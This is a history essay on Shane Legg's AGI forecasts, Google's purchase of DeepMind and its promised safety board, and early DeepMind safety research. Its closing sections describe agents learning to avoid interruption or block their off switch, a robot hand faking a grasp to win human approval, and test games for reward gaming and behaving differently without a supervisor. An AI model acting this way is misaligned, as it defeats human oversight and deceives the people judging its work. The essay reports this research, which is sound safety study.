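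The last question was what milestone would suggest that human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg said AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and apply what it learned in one game to others.

### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg made his best-known remark about extinction in reply to a contributor's question about "badly done AI". The contributor asked for the probabilities of human extinction and human suffering, assuming in both cases that someone had made the AI badly.

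Legg said that people would probably die out eventually, and that technology would probably play a part, but that this could take as long as a million years. He wrote that he didn't know how likely people were to die out within about a year of human-level AI, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg used two very different numbers to show how little he knew, and he said before and after them that he had no estimate. Quoting them as a forecast of a "5 to 50 per cent" risk of extinction is misleading, because a forecaster who gives a range is claiming that the true figure probably lies inside it, and Legg did not claim that.

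People who quote Legg also usually leave out the assumption that the AI is badly made. The overall risk is the probability of extinction if AI is badly made, multiplied by the chance that someone makes it badly. If that chance were one in five, 5 per cent would become 1 per cent and 50 per cent would become 10 per cent. Legg did not say how likely he thought badly made AI was. He also didn't repeat the assumption in his answer, so he may have been thinking about AI in general, though even then his answer would not be an estimate.

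The remark also does not show that Legg thought the risk was small. He seriously considered 50 per cent possible, so he could not have been confident that the danger was remote, and he had ranked AI above every other risk of the century.

Legg was more definite about prolonged suffering, which he thought was quite unlikely because a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. He also did not expect anyone to design a machine to maximise suffering.

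### Two different forecasts in one year

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. Unless something like a nuclear war happened, his forecast for the arrival of human-level AGI was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. These figures do not fit the dates he had given in June.

A log-normal distribution suits waiting times, which cannot be less than zero but can be very long. The wait is as likely to be more than twice its middle value, the median, as less than half of it. The few very long waits pull the mean above the median, while the mode lies below it. If m is the median wait in years and s measures the spread, then:

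- The mode is m × e^(−s²).
- The mean is m × e^(s²/2).
- The wait has a 10 per cent chance of being shorter than m × e^(−1.28s), and a 10 per cent chance of being longer than m × e^(1.28s).

Legg's June dates are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011, so m is 17. The gap between 7 and 17 gives a spread of 0.69, and the gap between 17 and 39 gives 0.65, which are close enough for one curve with a spread of about 0.67 to fit all three dates. The curve's mode is 17 × e^(−0.449), or about 11 years (2022), and its mean is 17 × e^(0.224), or about 21 years (2032).

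The December figures, a mode of 14 years and a mean of 17, give a narrower curve, with a spread of about 0.36 and a median of about 16 years.

| | June 2011 | December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance by | 2018 (stated) | 2021 |
| Most likely year | 2022 | 2025 (stated) |
| 50 per cent chance by | 2028 (stated) | 2027 |
| Mean | 2032 | 2028 (stated) |
| 90 per cent chance by | 2050 (stated) | 2036 |

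The two forecasts give nearly the same date for when AGI becomes more likely than not, but Legg was much more certain in December. In June he gave a 10 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive until after 2050, while the December curve implies a chance of less than 1 per cent.

The December figures have the same mode and mean as the 2009 forecast, so Legg really had left that forecast unchanged. Only the June dates differ, perhaps because he answered the email quickly without checking them against his own curve. Being asked directly for an early and a late date may also have made him take both extremes more seriously. Either way, June's wider range is easier to defend, given Shulman's objection that Legg was too confident.

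### The proto-AGI that Legg expected by 2019

In the same December post, Legg also made a forecast that was easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, control of movement and language, nearly all of them learned rather than programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had built programs that learned each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. But Gato did not process sound and usually needed extra training to take on a new task.

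The forecast was therefore wrong about the date by more than two years. A large team might have been able to build such a system in 2019 if it had seriously tried. But this only partly excuses the miss, because Legg had said what he expected to see, not what would be technically possible. He was right about the general direction, at a time when most AI programs did a single task.

### Still 2028

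Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2023 interview that he still saw a 50-50 chance of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported, in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, that he would not be surprised if AGI had not happened by then.

The 50 per cent figure came from the LessWrong interview, although both outlets traced this forecast to his blog in 2011. The blog gave 2028 as the mean of a distribution in which the chance of AGI by that year was about 57 per cent.

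Legg told Patel that he took from a book by Kurzweil, which he read in 2001, the idea that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. By 2023, he thought there was enough computing power for AGI.

Repeating the same odds for the same date changes a forecast, because the odds should fall as years pass without AGI. On the June 2011 curve, AGI had about a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2023. Since it had not arrived, the chance of it arriving by 2028 should have fallen from 50 to about 28 per cent. On the December curve, the chance should have fallen from 57 to about 45 per cent. Legg must have seen progress that made up for the lost time, especially if he really believed the June dates.

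Large language models are the likely explanation. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg compared them to the ideal predictor central to AIXI. They predicted sequences extremely well, and he thought researchers could build powerful agents by adding search and a way to learn from rewards. The models still lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and recall it the next day. He thought more research was needed but saw no big obstacles.

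He also explained how he would recognise an AGI. A machine would first have to match people on a broad set of tests of typical human abilities. Critics would then look for an ordinary mental task that people could do and the machine could not. If they tried hard and found none, he would accept that the machine was probably an AGI.

Legg later divided AGI into stages in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which The Decoder summarised in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, which is close to what he had told Patel. "Full AGI" can achieve everything the human mind can, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

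He was still "comfortable" with the 50 per cent figure in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He thought it was too early to say that anyone had achieved AGI, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently said so. By then, either of his 2011 curves would have put the chance of AGI by 2028 below 25 per cent.

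Two months later, in November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Legg had finally raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028, from 50 to 65 per cent. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) dated the change to 25 November, five days after a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

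The timing suggests that this and other recent results influenced Legg, but neither outlet quoted his reasons. By his definitions, a great proof is better evidence of progress towards full AGI than of minimal AGI, because a machine could prove a famous theorem and still fail at something most people find easy.

### What he has said about the danger since 2011

In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. Many leading AI researchers and executives also signed it, so the subject was no longer a fringe concern, as Legg had expected would happen once people took AGI seriously.

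By October of that year he had a more concrete idea of how to make AGI safe. He told Patel that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was probably "not a winning strategy", and that developers would have to give it good values from the start. He wanted the system to reason about a hard choice as a careful person would, by listing its options, predicting the results of each and judging them by its ethical principles. Training a model to give better first answers might help, but he doubted it would be reliable enough.

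Patel objected that the usual worry is that an AI will aim for results people don't want, not that it will fail to foresee the results of its actions. Careful reasoning does not solve this problem, since a machine with bad goals could use it to pursue them more effectively. Legg agreed that developers would also have to teach the system ethics and tell it which values to follow. Doing this was still the hard part, and it was much of what Yudkowsky had meant by Friendly AI.

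In September 2026 Legg helped launch the DeepMind Institute, which was set up to widen public discussion of AGI. At the launch, he warned that AI's abilities must not outpace the means of controlling it. Asked about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of the most advanced models, he said it was "worth considering", according to CNA. He does not appear to have published another figure for the risk of extinction since 2011.

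## Google's purchase and the promised safety board, 2013 to 2021

Hassabis had always told DeepMind's employees that the company would remain independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In January 2014 he and his co-founders sold the company to Google. They tried to make up for the lost independence with conditions, mainly a ban on military use and a board to oversee any AGI. They later spent years asking Google for legal separation.

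### Why the founders sold

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that an auction changed Hassabis's mind. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million to join. They decided to auction themselves to find out what they were worth, and DeepMind bid but soon dropped out. The three stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

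DeepMind had raised only about $26 million in its first two rounds. Google had paid far more than that for three people, and Hassabis concluded that he had to sell.

Accounts disagree about whether DeepMind was also short of money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) claims that venture capital backers had broken their promises and left the lab without the money it needed. Hodson wrote that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The company's filings support Hodson. They show that DeepMind had ample cash at the end of 2012 and that investors were still buying new shares a month before the sale. The claim of broken promises may be a garbled version of Thiel's refusal to invest again.

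DeepMind had enough cash for the next year or two, but not enough to build AGI. In 2017, under Google, it spent £200 million on staff alone, nearly five times what investors had supplied before the sale. It lost £282 million that year. A lab with a rich owner spends more freely, so these figures overstate what DeepMind would have needed on its own. Even so, it is hard to see how games could have paid for a serious attempt at AGI, and Hassabis had already closed one games studio.

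Computing power mattered at least as much. Hassabis said his ambition was to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence", and according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports Mallaby's view that the sale gave DeepMind a rich parent company, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked twelve years later.

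The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic did raise enough money without selling themselves, though with difficulty. Hassabis had no such example to follow in 2013. OpenAI also came to rely on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, so staying independent might only have postponed the problem for DeepMind.

### Google's offer

Musk probably helped interest Google in DeepMind. He had invested $5 million in the company to keep an eye on it, after Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines might get rid of people. According to *The control key* (2023), a magazine article about Musk, he described DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page a few weeks after Hassabis's warning. Page later saw DeepMind's program play old Atari video games that it had learned by itself, and wanted to buy the company.

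Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*, a news report written when the deal became public, gives two figures: $400 million from the technology site Re/code and more than $500 million from The Information. Hodson later put the price at $600 million, and Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million. The later figures are probably more accurate, since the reporters had more time to find people who knew. Some of the difference may also come from whether each figure includes the part of the founders' and early employees' payment that depended on their staying for several years.

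Google was paying mostly for people when it bought DeepMind, as it had been in its earlier deal with Hinton and his students. DeepMind had about 50 employees, so the $650 million price came to about $13 million each. The earlier deal had come to just under $15 million each.

### Facebook and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept their conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. The *Book review* gives a different reason for the failure of the talks. After a conversation with Zuckerberg, Hassabis was convinced that Zuckerberg did not see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons could be true, since a buyer who thought AI was one of several promising technologies would see no point in a special board to control it. According to other reports, Facebook ended the talks in late 2013.

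Tallinn, a DeepMind director at the time, also said that Google's offer was not the best "in pure financial terms". He told The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that the company chose Google partly because it promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations. A bigger payout for the founders would also not necessarily have meant a higher price for every shareholder. But if Metz and colleagues are right, the founders gave up some of their own money to get the conditions, which suggests that they were serious about them.

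The third offer came from Musk and Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) dates their attempt to late 2013. At a party in Los Angeles, the two shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Mallaby puts Musk's attempt in early 2014, so it may have continued into the new year.

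Nobody has reported how much Musk and Nosek offered. The reviewer of Mallaby's book found conflicting accounts of whether Google or the two men promised DeepMind more autonomy. The reviewer also doubted that Musk could have raised enough money without Thiel.

Musk was the bidder most afraid of AI, and Page was close to the opposite extreme. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring people over digital life. Hassabis may not have known in 2013 how far Page would go, but he chose the buyer with the most computing power and relied on the contract, rather than the buyer, for caution. Selling to Musk would have had a similar weakness, because it would also have put AGI under the control of one very rich man.

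### What Google agreed to

The New York Times investigation, the best source for the conditions, lists two: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology.

The public learned of the board from a leak, which Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* for The Information on 26 January 2014, the day the sale became known. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed.

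Five years later, Hodson reported that in the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drawn up by senior barristers in London. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under the control of an Ethics Board, so Google could not take it on its own authority. A second source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and nobody has published its text.

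These accounts differ on how much power the board had. Tallinn said it would "oversee and consult" DeepMind's work. A board with only that power could object to Google's plans but not stop them. In Hodson's account, the board could refuse to hand over an AGI, which would have been an extraordinary concession for a buyer. That account relies on one anonymous person familiar with the deal, who described the board's legal position as solid.

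Even in the strong version, the board's control began only when AGI was created, and no published account explains who would decide that this had happened. In September 2026, Legg and executives at other companies still disagreed about whether anyone had built an AGI. Google could have used a very powerful system for years while maintaining that it was not yet an AGI.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, almost 19 months after the sale, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was a member. Page and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, were also there, about a month after Musk and Page had quarrelled at the party. DeepMind explained its plans to them.

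By the end of the year Musk and Hoffman were both supporting OpenAI, a new rival to DeepMind. Hassabis was furious. In Mallaby's telling, he had invited them in good faith, and they had used what they heard "to double-cross him".

The board is not known to have met again. R&D World says it met only once, while Metz and colleagues call the SpaceX meeting its first and mention no other. DeepMind has never explained what happened. The most likely reason is that a safety board needs to hear about a company's most sensitive work, and Hassabis could hardly keep describing that work to people who were backing a competitor.

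Hassabis gave no sign of trouble in public. When The Guardian asked him about the board in January 2016, five months after the meeting, he said that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". He said it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters and, for the time being, was mainly educating its members.

He may have been describing a failure favorably, or he may already have been assembling a different group. A year later a spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts "from outside the field of AI" who had dealt with ethical questions in other sciences. Musk and Hoffman do not fit that description, which suggests that DeepMind had started again with a different kind of member. If Hodson's source was right about the founders' seats, a board of some kind still existed in 2019.

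Both kinds of board member had a drawback. In 2015 few people outside the laboratories understood AGI and took its dangers seriously, and some of those who did were rich enough to start a competing laboratory. Experts from other sciences had no reason to compete, but DeepMind would have to teach them about AGI before they could judge the company's work, so they would depend on DeepMind for what they knew.

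Nick Bostrom defended the slow progress, telling The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term questions, so doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. He said he could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a way to oversee how the buyer used the group's inventions. This is a fair defence of choosing members slowly, but it does not justify keeping their names secret, because without names or minutes outsiders could not tell whether the board was doing its work.

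### The panel that DeepMind did make public

DeepMind was much more open about a second board, which reviewed its work with British hospitals. This board first met in June 2016, and its members included the editor of The Lancet, a leading medical journal. Suleyman, who ran the health work, promised that DeepMind would not pay the members and that they could criticise it in public.

One of them, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. They also said Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside member of a company's board. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, argued that members' freedom to speak openly gave them a more radical form of oversight than Bracken had expected.

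In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google was absorbing its health division. The hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services, and many people took the move as a broken promise. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent.

The panel could embarrass DeepMind but had no power over Google. DeepMind's next public step, in October 2017, was to launch an "ethics and society" unit, as reported in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The unit gave outsiders no more control, because its job was to study the effects of new technology, not to approve or block what the company did.

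### The attempt to become independent

By then relations with the parent company had become more difficult. In 2015 Google had reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet, with Page in charge of Alphabet and Sundar Pichai running Google. Page had always been sympathetic to AGI research and once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Pichai, who was thinking more about the near future. Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, was known for cutting back projects that lost money, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be next.

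The founders wanted a legal structure that would protect them from such changes. Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had been negotiating with Google for years. According to Singh's summary of her story, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), one option was to separate part of DeepMind from Google, and another was to give DeepMind the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. Shareholders can sell an ordinary company or replace its directors, but a non-profit has no owners to share its profits, so a buyer cannot simply purchase control.

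According to The Verge's retelling in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders argued that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google answered that the plan made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind.

The founders did have some bargaining power, because many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and any who left might join a competitor. But DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. If it had become independent, either someone else would have had to cover losses on that scale or Google would have had to keep paying while giving up control. Both options were difficult, and Google had little reason to accept the second.

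DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Olson reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures "over the years" and still had operational autonomy.

DeepMind's autonomy has come under more pressure since. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Engineers quoted in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) feared that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its freedom over research.

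### Influence and enforcement

The conditions of the 2014 sale are some of the best evidence that the early AI risk community influenced DeepMind. Founders who sell a company usually bargain over money and jobs. DeepMind's founders also bargained over who would control a machine that did not exist, and probably accepted less money to get those terms. Few people outside the community thought such a machine was worth planning for, but Legg and Tallinn did, and both sat on the company's board. Metz and colleagues also state as fact that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, which makes a personal introduction in 2010 more likely than the other evidence did.

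The founders also had other motives. They would have sat on the board and held much of its power to keep AGI from Google. Suleyman, the founder furthest from the risk community, pressed hardest for the board. The ban on military use reflects a more common worry than losing control of a machine. The risk community's influence is therefore clearest in the decision to make special rules for AGI.

The argument that the terms bound nobody is stronger. Google gave up nothing by promising to share control of a future AGI in 2014, when most researchers thought such a machine was far away or impossible. After the sale Google owned all of DeepMind, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a British company's directors. If the directors were responsible for enforcing the agreement, Google could have replaced them with people who would not. To bind Google, the agreement would have needed to give someone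 outside the company the right to enforce it, and no account mentions such a person.

The founders' own conduct also suggests that they did not think the agreement was enough. They knew its terms, yet they spent years asking for a new legal structure on the ground that no single corporation should control AGI. They would have had much less reason to do so if the agreement had securely kept AGI out of Google's sole control. They may also have wanted protection for their current research, which the agreement did not cover.

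Google left DeepMind largely alone for the first five years, as Hodson acknowledged. The agreement may have helped, but Page's enthusiasm and the risk of losing researchers would have helped too. Olson's report did not mention what had become of the original board, so the agreement may still be in force and apply if an AGI is built.

The ban on military use is easier to test because it did not depend on a future invention. No published account explains who was supposed to enforce it. In August 2026, defence contracts were a source of discontent among insiders, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), so whatever terms the founders secured in 2014 had not settled the question of military work for the people who worked there.

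## Hassabis and the AI safety community, 2010 to 2017

The safety board gave DeepMind's founders some say over AGI inside Google, but not at other laboratories. Hassabis thought AGI would be safest if no other laboratory was close to building it. He shared this belief with people in the AI risk community and met them regularly after the sale.

### The single-project plan

Hassabis imagined "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" who would work only on creating a safe superintelligence, according to Mallaby's biography of him, quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*. Mallaby compares this with the Manhattan Project's secret site in New Mexico and with *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted boy trains on a space station to fight aliens. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it was more a hope than a worked-out plan.

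The argument for having only one laboratory build AGI is that two laboratories racing each other both have a reason to cut safety tests short, because the other might finish first while they are testing. A laboratory with no rival can test for as long as it needs to.

Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario, using a term from Bostrom. Bostrom applied it to any world with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government, whether or not AI was involved. Hassabis was thinking about who would build the machine, but his project could lead to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to stop everyone else from building one.

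The plan needed nearly everyone capable of building AGI to join, and any of them could leave and start a rival. A project with no rivals would also have nobody outside it who knew enough to check its work.

Legg had rejected the Singularity Institute's version of this plan in 2009, preferring to start with several competing teams. Unlike the institute, Hassabis did not require a provably correct design. But he was closer than Legg to the institute's position on the number of projects, although he had weaker ties to it.

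### Before 2015

Mallaby thinks Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, which is fair as a description of his background and outlook. But Hassabis dealt with the crowd from the start. He spoke at its conference in 2010, took Thiel's money in 2011 and had Tallinn on his board from the end of that year.

A less flattering explanation is that he needed investors. The Critic describes him as "leveraging this elite social network to fund his DeepMind startup" and credits him with a talent for showmanship. His long preparation for meeting Thiel fits that description. But an interest in money does not explain his warning to Musk or the conditions he sought from Google.

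Hassabis gave the warning and negotiated the conditions in private. His known public remarks from 2010 were about how to build AGI.

Hassabis's behaviour after January 2014 is a better test of his motives, because DeepMind by then had Google's money and no longer needed the community's donors.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

A year after the sale, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman helped to organise a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hosted it. The three men were among the eleven members of the scientific committee, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tallinn helped to pay for the event.

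The conference ran from 2 to 5 January and brought the risk community together with leading academics and people from industry. The attendees included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Google's general counsel and the president of the main association of AI researchers.

On the Sunday morning, Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers had asked participants to save questions about ethics and machines' goals for the afternoon. Legg joined the afternoon panel on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", alongside Yudkowsky and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk gave talks in the same session. As at the 2010 Summit, Hassabis explained how to build AGI and Legg debated it with Yudkowsky.

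What Hassabis said is not public. The organisers barred reporters and did not allow anyone to share a talk without the speaker's permission. Most speakers released their slides, but he did not.

On 11 January the three founders signed an open letter, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and more than 65 others, as reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk that Tallinn co-founded. Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first draft, and more than 5,000 people eventually signed, according to the Future of Humanity Institute.

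According to *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef 2015), the signatories argued that AI was advancing quickly enough to justify research on making it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. A company could easily support this, because it could do the extra research without giving up anything it already did. Signing is therefore weak evidence of how much Hassabis would sacrifice for safety.

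Helping to organise the conference was a larger contribution. Five years earlier, most AI researchers had avoided the subject of superintelligence. They probably found it easier to attend because the invitation came from the founders of a laboratory that Google had just bought for hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Bostrom and Oxford

Hassabis and Bostrom met at both of the Future of Life Institute's large conferences, in 2015 and 2017. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, his book on AI risk, six months before the first conference. In 2016 he publicly defended DeepMind's slow progress in setting up its safety board.

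DeepMind's working relationship with Bostrom's institute mattered more than these meetings. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the institute, wrote a paper with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau in 2016. Jan Leike was affiliated with both organisations when he appeared at the 2017 conference.

Hassabis also had ties to Cambridge. *Machine superintelligence and humanity*, from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes a one-day conference that he and Tallinn attended, with subjects ranging from regulation to theology. According to CSER's *A Conversation on the Future of Intelligence*, he also joined a panel at the university's alumni festival on whether people would one day share the planet with "non-biological intelligences". Tallinn's centre helped to organise the panel.

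### Asilomar, January 2017

DeepMind played a larger part in the second conference, held at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), Hassabis spoke on human-level AI and joined two panels, Legg spoke on superintelligence, and Suleyman discussed automation and jobs. Two of the company's safety researchers, Leike and Viktoriya Krakovna, were also on the programme.

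Hassabis's second panel was on superintelligence, with eight others including Bostrom, Tallinn, Kurzweil and Musk. Musk had been supporting a rival laboratory for more than a year. All nine agreed that superintelligence was possible, according to The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017). The organisers had chosen people who took the idea seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other researchers thought.

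When asked what problem people should start working on now, Hassabis named coordination. He said he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish, where corner cutting starts happening". Developers might cut safety work, he said, because it did not make their systems more capable and could even hold them back. He expected this to be especially hard to prevent between governments. These remarks come from an informal transcription in Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, so the wording may be slightly off.

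As a remedy, he suggested that the most capable developers could agree on safety procedures, and perhaps agree to spend about three years verifying their systems before going further.

Bostrom had a different answer to the same problem. He thought the speed of progress was very hard to change, because so many forces were driving it. He saw the best hope as the leader being far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the critical stage. He could imagine a slow transition only if a single developer was in a position to stop and think.

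Bostrom's answer was close to Hassabis's old plan, while Hassabis now described an agreement among several developers. He may have concluded that a single project was no longer possible after OpenAI was founded. An agreement is harder to keep than a lead because a laboratory that secretly carried on during the three years would gain three years on the others. Each laboratory would therefore need a way to check on the rest. In the published extracts, Hassabis did not explain how they could do this.

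The conference also produced 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety (Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*). This principle matches Hassabis's concern almost exactly, but it was voluntary and set no procedure for cooperating.

### Legg's safety team

Legg was responsible for safety research at DeepMind. In 2016 and 2017 he built up a technical team, partly from people who shared his intellectual background. Leike, for example, had written his doctorate under Hutter, as Legg had. Krakovna, another member of the team, also belonged to the Future of Life Institute.

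#### Agents that do not resist interruption

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about machines that learn from rewards and that people sometimes need to stop. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. As an unintended result, the robot may learn to stay indoors. A more capable machine might learn to keep people away from its off switch.

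Suppose that fetching a box earns 1 point, sorting earns 0.6 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Whether the robot keeps going outside depends on how it learns:

- **Sarsa**, a standard learning method, values each step by what the robot actually does next. Half its trips end in an interruption, so going outside is worth 0.5. The robot stays in and sorts.
- **Q-learning**, another standard method, values each step by the best thing the robot could do next. Once outside, the best thing is to fetch the box, even if a person then makes the robot do something else. Going outside is still worth 1, and the robot keeps doing it.

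Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change. They also proved that an ideal agent similar to AIXI, with unlimited computing power, can have it. Interruptions must still leave the agent enough freedom to keep learning.

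The result shows that not every reward-seeking machine must learn to resist its off switch. However, the proofs cover only what an agent does after unlimited experience, and a real machine could cause harm long before that. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether every learning method could be adapted in the same way.

#### Learning what people want

In June 2017 researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Paul Christiano of OpenAI was the first author, and Leike and Legg were co-authors. The researchers wanted to train a program to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily describe in a formula, such as a good backflip.

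The method repeats four steps:

1. The program tries things out in a simulation, at first almost at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour that people pick.
4. The first program learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

The predictor gives each moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is:

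P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predictor gives A about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. With equal totals, the chance is 50 per cent. If the person chooses B, the predictor lowers its score for behaviour like A's and raises its score for behaviour like B's.

A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. A formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip. On eight standard robot tasks, training on about 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. On seven Atari games, about 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The program never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than a program trained on the real score, because people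 gave it credit for getting close to other cars before it had learned to overtake them. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the programs did.

This was a practical step towards choosing a machine's goals, a problem that Legg's measure of intelligence had left out. It also exposed a new difficulty. In one test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. People had rewarded what they saw, and a more capable machine would have more ways to look good without doing what they wanted. The method later became important for making chatbots useful, including DeepMind's.

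#### Tests for unsafe behaviour

In November 2017 Leike, Legg and six colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test games on grids of squares. Each tests for one safety problem:

- **Interruption:** on the way to its goal the agent may be stopped, and it can press a button that prevents this.
- **Side effects:** a box blocks the way, and pushing it in the easiest direction leaves it stuck in a corner for good.
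- **Absent supervisor:** the agent loses points for taking a forbidden short cut, but only when a supervisor is present.
- **Gaming the reward:** an agent that should water tomatoes can instead step on a square that makes all the tomatoes look watered.
- **Changing itself:** the agent can drink whisky, which earns points but makes most of its later moves random.
- **New surroundings:** the agent trains near a pool of lava, and the lava then moves.
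- **Friends and enemies:** another player hides a reward and may be trying to help or to cheat the agent.
- **Safe learning:** the agent must find its way around an island without ever falling into the water, even during training.

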